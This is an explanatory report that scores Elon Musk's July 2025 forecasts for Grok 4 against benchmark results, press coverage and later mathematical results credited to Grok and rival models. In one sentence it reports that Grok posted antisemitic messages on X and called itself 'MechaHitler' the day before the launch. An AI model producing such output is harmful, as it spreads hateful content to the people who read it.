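# Elon Musk's July 2025 claims about Grok 4, checked against what happened

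## What Musk said on 9 July 2025 and how it can be scored

Grok 4 is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and computer code. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released it on the night of 9 July 2025 in a livestream on X, the social network Musk controls. During the livestream, Musk said the model was above PhD level in every academic subject. He predicted that Grok would invent useful technologies by the end of 2026 and find new physics within two years. He also predicted that the first really good AI video game and the first watchable AI film would arrive in 2026. As of 6 December 2026, two of the deadlines he set that night have passed, four fall on 31 December 2026 and one falls in July 2027.

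xAI had brought out the first Grok in 2023. In March 2025 it took over X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in turn in February 2026; Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) puts xAI's own value in that deal at $250 billion. xAI is now SpaceX's AI division and goes by SpaceXAI, though Musk said in October 2026 that it would become SpaceXSI, as Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026).

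The launch covered Grok 4, which works on a question alone, and Grok 4 Heavy, in which several copies of the model work on the same question at once and then compare their results. Musk likened Heavy to a study group. Access cost $30 a month for Grok 4 and $300 a month for Heavy, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI Debuts Grok 4, Claims Major Performance Gains* (Velazquez, 2025). xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), calls the model the most intelligent in the world but includes none of Musk's forecasts. He made them out loud, so scoring them depends heavily on the record of what he said.

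### The record

The stream began more than an hour late, after 9 p.m. Pacific time, according to Israel Hayom's *Musk makes audacious claim on Grok; crowd silent*. It was already 10 July on the American east coast and in Europe, which is why many reports give the later date. At one point 1.5 million people were watching, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). Nobody on stage mentioned that Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X the day before and called itself "MechaHitler".

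The fullest record is the transcript of a podcast episode, Elon Musk Thinking's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). Software produced the transcript, and parts of it are badly wrong, such as "grawflor happy" for Grok 4 Heavy. The episode lasts 37 minutes, while Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* describes an hour-long demonstration, so the podcaster may have cut some of the recording.

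Most of the transcription errors are harmless, but in the physics forecast the software put a full stop after "new physics". This attaches "next year" to "almost certainly", so Musk seems to call a discovery in 2026 almost certain. Israel Hayom, Velazquez and Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, all print the forecast as one unbroken sentence, in which "next year" goes with "might". All three also confirm the wording of the forecast about new technologies, and Buntz quotes the game and film forecasts. Buntz leaves out the television forecast that Musk made between those two, so its exact wording comes from the machine transcript and is a little less reliable.

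### The claims in Musk's words

Musk said that "with respect to academic questions", Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". Axios noted that he first called Grok smarter than almost all graduate students, a few minutes later said it was at PhD level in everything, and a minute after that said it was better than PhD level. The phrase "with respect to academic questions" limits the claim to the sort of question an examiner might set. Musk added at once that the model might lack common sense and had not yet invented or discovered anything. xAI backed the claim with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. In a written post of 10 July, which ForkLog (2025) reproduced, Musk claimed less, and only about two subjects, writing that Grok 4 "essentially never gets math/physics exam questions wrong" unless they are "skillfully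 adversarial".

Musk said it was "just a matter of time" before Grok invented things. He said it "may discover new technologies as soon as later this year", meaning 2025, but was much more confident about 2026, saying he "would be shocked if it has not done so next year". When he repeated the forecast, he narrowed it to technologies "that are actually useful", due "no later than next year, and maybe end of this year", so a new technology that nobody can use does not count.

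Musk also gave two timelines for new physics. He said Grok "might discover new physics next year", and "within two years, I'd say almost certainly". A few minutes later, he sketched how this could happen. xAI would give Grok professional engineering software and an accurate physics simulator, and eventually Tesla's humanoid robots would let it test its hypotheses in the real world. Israel Hayom nevertheless complained that Musk never explained how a chatbot would discover new physics.

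Both of these forecasts are about Grok, so a discovery by an OpenAI or Google model would not fulfil them. Later versions of Grok count, because Musk said "Grok" without a version number and told the same audience that the company would finish training its next underlying model within weeks.

The entertainment forecasts came near the end, after xAI had shown a shooter game that a developer made with Grok 4. Musk expected "the first really good AI video game" in 2026. He also said that the first half hour of "watchable TV" would probably come in 2025 and the "first watchable AI movie" probably in 2026. He did not mention Grok in any of these forecasts, so a watchable 2026 film made with a competitor's video model would prove him right about the movie.

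Just before this, however, he had separately forecast that the next version of his own company's model would use a game engine, the software on which studios build games, to produce a game that runs on a PC, console or phone. He expected that "probably this year, and if not this year, certainly next year". He used no word as strong as "certainly" for the good game, but making a game that runs is also much easier. He did not tie the larger promises to his own company until October 2025, when he said that xAI's studio would release a "great" game and Grok would make a watchable film, both before the end of 2026, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a ‘great AI-generated game’*.

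The tests in the last column are the author's, since Musk offered none.

| Claim | Subject | Strength of hedge | Deadline | Test for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than PhD level on academic questions | Grok 4 | None ("no exceptions") | None: true or false at launch | Strict: beats PhD holders in their own field, in every subject, on new questions. Lenient: beats a typical PhD holder on exam questions from all subjects together |
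| Useful new technology in 2025 | Grok | Weak ("may", "maybe") | 31 December 2025 | Strict: Grok originates a device, material or method that is new, works and finds users. Lenient: Grok makes an essential contribution to one |
| Useful new technology by the end of 2026 | Grok | Strong ("shocked" if not) | 31 December 2026 | As above |
| New physics in 2026 | Grok | Weak ("might") | 31 December 2026 | Strict: experiment confirms a law or phenomenon that Grok proposed first. Lenient: physicists accept a new theoretical result that depended on Grok |
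| New physics within two years | Grok | Strong ("almost certainly") | About 9 July 2027 | As above |
| Half an hour of watchable TV | AI in general | Medium ("probably") | 31 December 2025 | Strict: a 30-minute programme with AI-made picture and sound that viewers praise as television. Lenient: 30 minutes of mostly AI-made video with a willing audience |
| First really good AI video game | AI in general | Medium ("would expect") | 31 December 2026 | Strict: AI makes most of a released game, code and art included, and critics rate it highly. Lenient: a well-reviewed game with a large AI-made share |
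| First watchable AI film | AI in general | Medium ("probably") | 31 December 2026 | Strict: a feature-length film with AI-made picture and sound that reviewers find worth watching. Lenient: a shorter film, or one with human voices or performances |

"Next year", said in July 2025, means the calendar year 2026, so Musk's prediction runs until 31 December 2026. Reading the phrase as "within twelve months" is possible but odd, and would give him almost half a year less.

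### What the press made of it

News summaries are an unreliable basis for scoring Musk because they often misstate what he said. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* had him predicting that Grok 4 itself would make "playable titles and watchable films by 2026", but his forecast was about the whole field. The "playable titles" probably come from his remark about games that run, which referred to the seventh version of xAI's foundation model, the general model underneath its products. Grok 4 is built on the sixth. Business Today's *Grok’s Next Step* (2025) misreported the seventh version as a product called "Grok 7". Scientific American's "by 2026" is also ambiguous, since it can mean before 2026 begins.

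Other outlets kept the subject of Musk's claims but changed their strength. TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update* changed "may" to "will likely" in his remark about a new technology in 2025, which turned a remark that could not be wrong into a testable forecast. It also called the film "feature-length", which is a reasonable strict reading of "movie" but not a word Musk used. TechRadar's *xAI debuts powerful Grok 4 AI model* (2025) quoted the PhD claim without the phrase about academic questions, so the claim appeared to cover everything a PhD's job involves, including research.

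In reports of the physics forecast, the most common errors were in the dates. TRT World's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4* said Grok would help discover new physics "later this year", but Musk had said that only of technologies. This would put his deadline at 31 December 2025, a year and a half before the one he gave. The headline of PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* says new physics will come "within the next year", though the article quotes the two-year deadline correctly. PinkNews erred in Musk's favour by replacing "within two years" and "almost certainly" with an ellipsis, so its readers saw only the "might". Velazquez's is the safest of the short accounts because it keeps both physics dates and the limit to academic questions.

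### Scoring rules

"Useful", "new" and "watchable" have no fixed meaning, so each claim is scored on both the narrowest fair reading (strict) and the most generous fair reading (lenient). It would be unfair, for example, to require a Nobel Prize or to count every clever chatbot answer as a new technology. If a claim passes on one reading and fails on the other, the dispute is more about what the words mean than about what happened.

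Each claim gets one of four verdicts. It is *met* if it came true in time, *missed* if it did not, and *open* if it has not come true but its deadline has not passed. It is *unscorable* if it is too vague to judge, like Musk's promise that Grok would one day "get every answer right in every exam", which had no date. As of 6 December 2026, a claim due by the end of the year cannot be scored as missed, even if it looks unlikely to come true in the remaining 25 days.

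A forecast with "may" in it can hardly be wrong. Even if Grok had invented nothing in 2025, it would still have been true in July that it might invent something. Counting such forecasts when they come true but not when they fail would bias the score in Musk's favor, so the two weak forecasts in the table are unscorable whatever happens. "I would be shocked if it has not" nearly rules out an outcome, so if that outcome occurs, he was wrong. Forecasts with "probably" or "would expect" can also be wrong, but a miss counts less against him.

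The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, puts a number on that price. It is the squared gap between the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

penalty = (*p* − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Musk gave no percentages, so reading "shocked if not" as 95% is the author's assumption. If Grok has produced a useful new technology by 31 December 2026, the score is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. If it has not, the score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which is 361 times as high. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

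The exact figure matters fairly little, because the penalty for a miss is heavy either way, at 0.81 for 90% and about 0.98 for 99%. "May" cannot be scored like this because it could mean 5% or 50%. The penalty for a miss would be 0.0025 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, and nothing in Musk's words shows which he meant.

A single bad score does not show that a forecaster judged badly, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong on one in twenty of the predictions he gives 95%. On average, though, exaggeration leads to a worse Brier score. Someone who believes 60% and says so can expect a penalty of 0.24, but if he says 95% for effect, he can expect 0.36.

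## Was Grok 4 better than PhD level in every subject?

Grok 4 did better on exam questions from all subjects combined than a typical PhD holder could, so Musk's claim was true on the lenient reading. But he had said "every subject, no exceptions", and on that strict reading the claim was false from the start, because Grok 4 was poor at mathematical proofs and at questions with images.

### xAI's evidence

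On stage, xAI relied mainly on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote on mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. One question xAI showed was about a reaction in organic chemistry, and another was about telling open from closed syllables in a Hebrew text. Most models scored in single digits when the exam came out in early 2025. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the closest competitor, scored 21.6% and 26.9%.

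Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on the full exam and 50.7% on the questions without images. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts* describes the 44.4% as a score without tools, but xAI captioned its chart of full-exam results "with Python and Internet tools". A model with web access may find some of the questions and answers that the exam's makers have published. When Epoch AI, a research group, tested Grok 4's mathematics, Heavy often found write-ups of other problems that the group wanted it to solve on its own.

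GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, allows a direct comparison with PhDs. PhD experts get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. The Pulse by 42neurons' *Grok 4 tops Artificial Analysis intelligence index* lists a score of 88.9% for Grok 4 Heavy. This is the best single piece of evidence for Musk's claim, but it covers only three subjects.

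In mathematics, Grok 4 Heavy got a perfect score on the 2025 AIME, an American school contest with short numerical answers, and 61.9% on the USAMO, a much harder contest that requires proofs. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found xAI's charts partly misleading. xAI had included scores with Python for the AIME and another contest, the HMMT, although both are meant to be done by hand. One AIME problem is to count the triples of whole numbers up to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can do this, but no model had solved the problem without one. xAI also graded the USAMO proofs itself and disclosed little about how, which Epoch AI noted was common in the industry. xAI paid for Epoch AI's evaluation, though Epoch AI kept editorial control.

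Two other launch results have little to do with PhD-level academic work. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly double the previous best. Humans can solve nearly all of the puzzles, according to Future Timeline (2025). In Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending machine business, Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694, against $844 for humans.

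Outside testers largely confirmed that Grok 4 was ahead of its competitors. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, gave it 73 on an index that combines several benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had 70 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had 64, according to Notebookcheck. Within that suite, Grok 4 scored lower than OpenAI's o4-mini on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-2, ran its own test of Grok 4 on an unpublished set of puzzles. It treated scores below 10% as noise and concluded that Grok 4 showed "non-zero levels of fluid intelligence", a much more modest claim than Musk made on stage.

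### Tests of harder work

Epoch AI also ran Grok 4 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that range from advanced undergraduate level to early-career research. Grok 4 solved 12% in one run and 14% in another, more than any other model the group had run except o4-mini. On the hardest tier, where a problem can take an expert weeks, it solved one of 48. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later compared Grok 4 Heavy with other models on that tier. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set the record at 13%, and Heavy scored lower.

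Two professional mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, tried out the standard Grok 4 for Epoch AI. They rated it about equal to other leading models but judged its proofs inadequate for research. Panova found it especially weak in algebraic combinatorics, her specialty. In one case it found formulas "which even experts might not know about" but got the final calculation wrong. Naskręcki warned that its false proofs could look very convincing. Both were impressed by how well it searched the mathematical literature, and Naskręcki thought he might use it first for that. On a grade-school word problem involving dozens, it was right in only six of ten attempts.

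The International Mathematical Olympiad took place a week after the launch, so its problems were new to every model. MathArena, a project that tests models on fresh contests, had Grok 4 write 32 answers to each problem and pick the best one. Human judges graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them. Grok 4 scored 12%, partly because many of its answers gave a result without an argument. With a prompt that xAI suggested, it reached 21%, but it never earned more than three of the seven points for a problem. A bronze medal required 45%, and unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI received 83% from other graders.

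Many mathematicians with PhDs would also struggle with timed Olympiad problems, so the result alone does not put Grok 4 below PhD level. It does contradict Musk's 10 July post about Grok 4's near-perfect exam answers. He had made an exception for trick questions, but Olympiad problems, though hard, are not trick questions.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) tested models on 71 small physics research problems, which more than 50 physicists wrote based on their own work. The answers are not on the internet and are hard to guess. The physicists compared the difficulty to warm-up exercises that a professor might give a junior graduate student, who is still years from a PhD. The paper did not test Grok 4, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models just behind it on the Artificial Analysis index, solved 1.4% and 2.0%. Grok 4 would have had to be many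 times better than these closest competitors to do well. GPT-5, which came out after Grok 4, solved 5.7%, or 12.6% with code and web search. Even in late 2026, the top score on the original problems is 35.7%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis.

Two further tests measured practical work. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for Grok 4 was about 1 hour 50 minutes, slightly longer than for o3, with a margin of error from under one hour to almost four. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare models' work with that of human experts, without telling them which was which. They rated Grok 4's work as good as the human's or better in about a quarter of cases, compared with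 nearly half for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI competes with xAI, but its own models also scored below Claude.

### From the scores to "every subject"

One weak subject is enough to make "every subject, no exceptions" false, and an average can hide a weak subject easily. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences together for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for only 4%, with the rest spread over other fields. A model could get every engineering question wrong and still match Grok 4's 38.6%, as long as it got 40.2% of everything else right:

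0.96 × 40.2% + 0.04 × 0% = 38.6%

A strong mathematics score could hide much weaker results in other subjects. A model that got 60% of the mathematics questions right would need only about 24% on the rest to reach the same total.

xAI admitted that Grok 4 was weak on questions with images. Musk told the audience that Grok was "sort of partially blind", and a colleague pointed out "a little dip" in the score once the exam included images, as Elon Musk Thinking records. The dip looks small because only about 14% of the questions have an image. If Heavy got 50.7% of the other 86% right, those questions supplied 43.6 of the 44.4 points it scored on the full exam, leaving 0.8 points for the image questions, or a score of about 6% on them. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that xAI ran Heavy the same way both times, and rounding could shift it by a few points. Even so, a model this weak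 with images is unlikely to match a PhD holder in fields like radiology or art history, where reading images is a large part of the expertise.

Musk's comparison with people was even weaker. He guessed that "any given human" would score "maybe five percent optimistically" on the exam, and nobody on stage gave a measured human score. His guess may well be about right for one person answering all 2,500 questions, but it compares Grok with a generalist. A physicist who correctly answered half the physics questions and none of the others would score only 4.5% overall, but would still outscore Grok 4 in physics if Grok's physics score was close to its overall average. To show that Grok was above PhD level in every subject, xAI would have had to give the chemistry questions to chemists and the Hebrew questions to Hebrew scholars, and compare scores field by field.

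The answer key is also unreliable in places. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research and found that about 29% had answers that conflicted with it. For example, the key gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, but oganesson is a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms, each lasting a fraction of a second. The exam's makers later reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. A knowledgeable biologist can therefore lose marks for a correct answer, though the errors do not obviously favour Grok. Artificial Analysis now also runs a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions.

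Musk's best defence is that he limited the claim to academic questions. That makes METR's software tasks and GDPval irrelevant to the claim, along with most of what Panova and Naskręcki said about research. His claim covered only the skill that exams test, answering questions someone else has already solved, and not a researcher's ability to find questions worth asking and notice when an answer is wrong.

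The exam's mix of subjects also supports Musk's claim on the lenient reading. A biologist who answered every biology and medicine question correctly would score 11% on the whole exam, plus any points from other fields. A mathematician who knew nothing else would have to answer 94% of the mathematics questions correctly to match Grok 4's 38.6%. No typical PhD holder would score close to that, so the claim is *met* for exam questions from all subjects together. This verdict does not depend on Musk's guess of 5%.

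Even with this defence, the claim is *missed* on the strict reading. Olympiad proofs and questions about images are also exam questions, and Grok 4 did badly on both. xAI never showed that Grok 4 beat specialists in each field, and the only comparison with specialists, GPQA, left out most subjects.

### "The smartest AI in the world"

Musk opened the livestream by calling Grok 4 the "smartest AI in the world". That was true if it means the highest average on the Artificial Analysis index, a respected set of tests, where Grok 4 led by three points. Grok 4 did less well on Epoch AI's own index, which also combines many benchmarks. It has 147 points there, the same as a model OpenAI had released a month earlier, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*.

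Grok 4's lead on the Artificial Analysis index lasted 29 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which set a new high of 68, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025). That is lower than Grok 4's earlier 73 because Artificial Analysis had changed the mix of tests. Grok 4 kept its lead longer on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored about 16% to GPT-5's 9.9%, though at a much higher cost per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. By the end of 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. The best ARC-AGI-2 score is now 96%. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4 has dropped to 83rd of 242 models.

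Grok 4's successors have done better, but none regained first place on the Artificial Analysis index in the summer of 2026. Grok 4.5 came fourth in July with 54 points (Artificial Analysis, *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026). In August Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Musk still called it "Objectively #1" (Terzo, *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI*, 2026). He also predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models" (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026).

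Competitors' models improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis updated its index in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, and none of the six highest-scoring models it named was a Grok model. In November, OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked second.

Musk seems to have been franker with his employees than with the public. Around 15 August 2026, a few days after the "Objectively #1" remark, he spoke to the staff of Cursor, which makes AI coding software and which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He told them that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets but that xAI had "fallen behind" and Grok needed to catch up, according to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), which relayed a report by The Information based on five anonymous insiders. This account fits Musk's public statement in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that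 he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

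## Has Grok discovered new technologies or new physics?

Grok has helped mathematicians reach several new results, but searches of preprints, news and the wider web found no new technology or physics credited to it. The searches were short and did not look for Grok 4.6 or later versions by name, so they may have missed something recent. Musk said he would be "shocked" if Grok did not discover a useful technology, and that forecast has 25 days left. His forecast that it would "almost certainly" discover new physics runs until July 2027.

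A result counts here if it is new, people outside the company have checked it, and Grok did an essential part of the work. A technology must also be in use. Musk applied a similar standard at the launch, when he said that exam questions were running out and that reality would be the ultimate test of an AI. According to Elon Musk Thinking, his examples of new technology were a better design for a car or rocket and a new medicine.

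A better car design is a low standard for new technology, since engineers improve cars all the time, but it still excludes theorems and ordinary software written with Grok's help. A developer had already made a shooter game that way, so if such software counted, the forecast would have come true before Musk made it.

### The route Musk described

Musk called the tools Grok 4 had at launch "primitive" and compared them with the ones engineers use at Tesla and SpaceX, including finite element analysis and computational fluid dynamics. Finite element analysis divides an object, such as a car body, into many small pieces and calculates the forces between them to predict where the object will bend or break. Computational fluid dynamics does something similar for moving air and liquids. Musk said Tesla's crash simulations were so accurate that when a physical test gave a different result, engineers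 assumed the test car was at fault. He promised that Grok would get such tools "later this year", meaning by the end of 2025. He gave no date for the next step, experiments with Tesla's Optimus robots.

The plan would also have eased a shortage of training problems. xAI trains Grok partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. One of Musk's colleagues said on stage that this requires hard problems whose answers can be checked reliably, and that these become scarcer as the model improves. Simulators and robots could supply new ones indefinitely, because testing a part shows whether it holds or breaks.

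Simulators help much less with new physics. A simulator works out the consequences of laws that its programmers already know, so it may lead to a better bracket or wing but is unlikely to reveal an unknown law. In xAI's own demonstration, Grok 4 had made an animation of two black holes colliding, and an xAI employee admitted that it used an approximation that goes wrong near the centre. Musk replied that xAI could give Grok the same model that physicists use. That would make the animation more accurate, but it would still show known physics. Robots could at least run experiments, though many open questions in physics depend more on particle colliders or telescopes than on manual work.

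It is unconfirmed whether xAI delivered the engineering tools on time or has since connected Grok to Optimus, so this report does not judge either promise. The results mathematicians have published with Grok came from conversations with the chatbot.

### Results credited to Grok

Grok's best-documented contribution concerns a question by the mathematician Carbery about how large a sum of functions can be. The triangle inequality sets a limit based on the size of each function. Carbery asked whether a tighter limit holds when the functions overlap only a little. His limit uses the square of an overlap score between 0 and 1 for each pair of functions. *Almost-Orthogonality in Lp Spaces* (Chen, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit does not always hold, using a counterexample that Grok Heavy constructed.

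Each function in the counterexample equals 1 on a region of its own and on one region that all the functions share, and 0 everywhere else. Any two functions overlap on only half their extent, but on the shared region all of them add together. The effect on the sum's size depends on a number *p*, which sets how much weight high peaks get in measuring size. With 100 functions and *p* = 3, the cube of the sum's size is 1,000,100, while Carbery's limit would allow only about 803,000.

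A random computer search had already given the mathematicians a counterexample, but they learned nothing from it about why the inequality failed. Grok's counterexample had a clear pattern, which showed them how far they had to weaken the inequality. The overlap score can have a power of at most *p*/(*p* − 1), or 1.5 when *p* = 3, where Carbery had asked for 2. Grok also proved the main lemma behind the corrected inequality, and the paper prints its proof almost unchanged.

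Grok's original counterexample was long and contained numerical errors, so the mathematicians had to clean it up. They also came up with the main idea for the hardest theorem in the paper, which is about sums of three functions. Grok drew plots and checked roughly thirty smaller inequalities for that proof, and without this help they would probably not have attempted such a long one. Two of the five authors are engineers at xAI, and the other three are mathematicians at universities. Anyone can check the published proofs.

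One of those three, Paata Ivanisvili of the University of California, Irvine, is the source of much of the mathematics credited to Grok. In early 2026 he reported that an internal test version of Grok 4.20 (which is older than Grok 4.5 despite its number) had found a new Bellman function for a problem he was exploring with students, according to Video Highlight's *GROK 4.20 cracked the code* (2026). A Bellman function gives the best achievable outcome from every starting point, and mathematicians use such functions to prove that a bound is as tight as possible. Grok took five minutes, according to the newsletter Natural 20. Ivanisvili had chosen the problem, so the newsletter went too far in concluding that AI can now find new proofs on its own.

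In May, he and a colleague published a longer list, *Grokability in five inequalities* (Ivanisvili and Xie, 2026). Its five results came from conversations with versions of Grok from 4 to a test version of 4.30. He and his colleague checked the proofs themselves and linked to the conversations. The Bellman function is not among the five.

The most substantial of them concerns the Gaussian perimeter, a measure of a shape's boundary that gives more weight to parts near the centre. The question is how large it can be for a convex shape, one without dents, in many dimensions. Grok raised the lower bound by about 9%, the first improvement to that constant since 2003. It kept the 2003 construction, supplied some missing proofs and adjusted the parameters. Another result, apparently not published before, gives the exact constant in an inequality about random signs when half must be plus and half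 minus.

The other three are weaker. One consists of two bounds that some experts already knew but had not published, and Ivanisvili co-wrote the earlier work on one of them. He and Xie write that it "should not be regarded as a new mathematical fact in itself". The last two are closely linked, because a better constant in one inequality automatically gives a better bound on Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where few pairs have the same sum.

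That better constant shows what Grok can add in a few minutes. Two mathematicians had used about 20,000 processor hours to prove that the constant is at least 1.28. Their argument subtracted an error term of 1/*m*², where *m* was 50. Grok noticed that the functions in question occupy an interval only half a unit long, which halves the error term:

1.28 + 1/50² − 1/(2 × 50²) = 1.28 + 0.0004 − 0.0002 = 1.2802

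Ivanisvili and Xie call this a minor refinement, but they were impressed that a single prompt could improve on such a large computation.

Musk announced another result in July 2026, writing that Grok 4.5 had "just solved" a problem in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. The problem was Graffiti Conjecture 284, which a computer program called Graffiti had generated about thirty years earlier. Kalak reported in *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* that a research agent named Capy, running on Grok 4.5, found a counterexample in less than ten minutes. The counterexample was the Hoffman–Singleton graph, a well-known network of 50 points, each joined to seven others. No independent mathematician had confirmed the result when Kalak wrote, though checking one known graph against one inequality should be easy. Because Graffiti produced conjectures automatically,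 this one may have stayed open for thirty years more because few people tried it than because it was difficult.

A further counterexample from Grok 4.5 became public on 10 July. It concerns hypercontractivity, a property of certain smoothing processes, on spheres of different dimensions. Mathematicians knew that the property held up to dimension three and failed by dimension thirteen, and Grok's example reportedly shows that it fails in dimension four. Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Cracks 30-Year-Old Graph Theory Conjecture, Musk Says* (2026) reports that a mathematician who had worked on the problem confirmed the example. Basenor is a poor source. It is a shop for Tesla accessories, and its article treats the sphere result and the graph conjecture as one discovery and mistakes Anthropic's model Fable for an unreleased xAI model.

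These successes also don't show how often Grok fails. Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Across AI models, only one to two percent of attempts succeeded, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that failures rarely get published while successes go viral.

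All of this is mathematics. A 9% better constant is not a device, a material or a method that anyone has put to use, and it adds nothing to what is known about the physical world. In Musk's defense, better mathematics often helps physics and engineering later, and bounds on the Gaussian perimeter already have uses in statistics and the theory of machine learning.

Grok might have improved a part at Tesla or SpaceX without the public knowing, since companies keep design work secret. Such an improvement would fit Musk's description of new technology. However, Musk used X to announce a counterexample to an obscure graph conjecture, so he would probably also have announced a rocket part that Grok had invented.

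### Discoveries by other companies' models

OpenAI and Anthropic models have solved more important mathematical problems than Grok has. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem in algebra, and others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

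Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 especially difficult conjectures, all open in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had solutions, many of which came at once that month, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. The mathematician who chose the problems estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

Physics offers fewer examples. Dubach writes in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a proof in theoretical physics that human physicists had not found. This is much closer to Musk's physics forecast than anything credited to Grok. If physicists accept the proof, it would meet the lenient reading of the forecast, though not the strict one, which requires an experiment. But a brief mention on a personal blog is weak evidence.

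AI seems closest to producing a useful technology in medicine. Dubach counts at least 75 AI-discovered drugs that have entered clinical trials, up from three in 2016, and puts their success rate in the first phase at 80 to 90%, about twice the traditional rate. But that phase mainly tests safety, and drugs in trials are not yet in medical use.

A disputed discovery in biology shows how hard it can be to establish what an AI contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished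 work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents did less of the essential work than Anthropic implied. Even if he is wrong, the enzyme system was not yet a technology in early October, because its function was still unknown. CRISPR itself became useful only after scientists understood what it did.

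### Verdicts on the four forecasts

Musk's forecast that Grok "may" discover a new technology in 2025 is *unscorable*, though no such technology turned up on either reading.

The much firmer forecast of a useful technology by the end of 2026 is still *open* for Grok. The remaining 25 days are hardly enough to invent something, make it work and find users for it, except perhaps in software. The forecast can therefore almost certainly come true only if Grok has already made an invention that has yet to be announced. If no such announcement comes, Musk will have missed a forecast he made with great confidence. For AI in general, the cases above also leave the question *open*, since the drugs are still in trials and the enzyme system had no known use.

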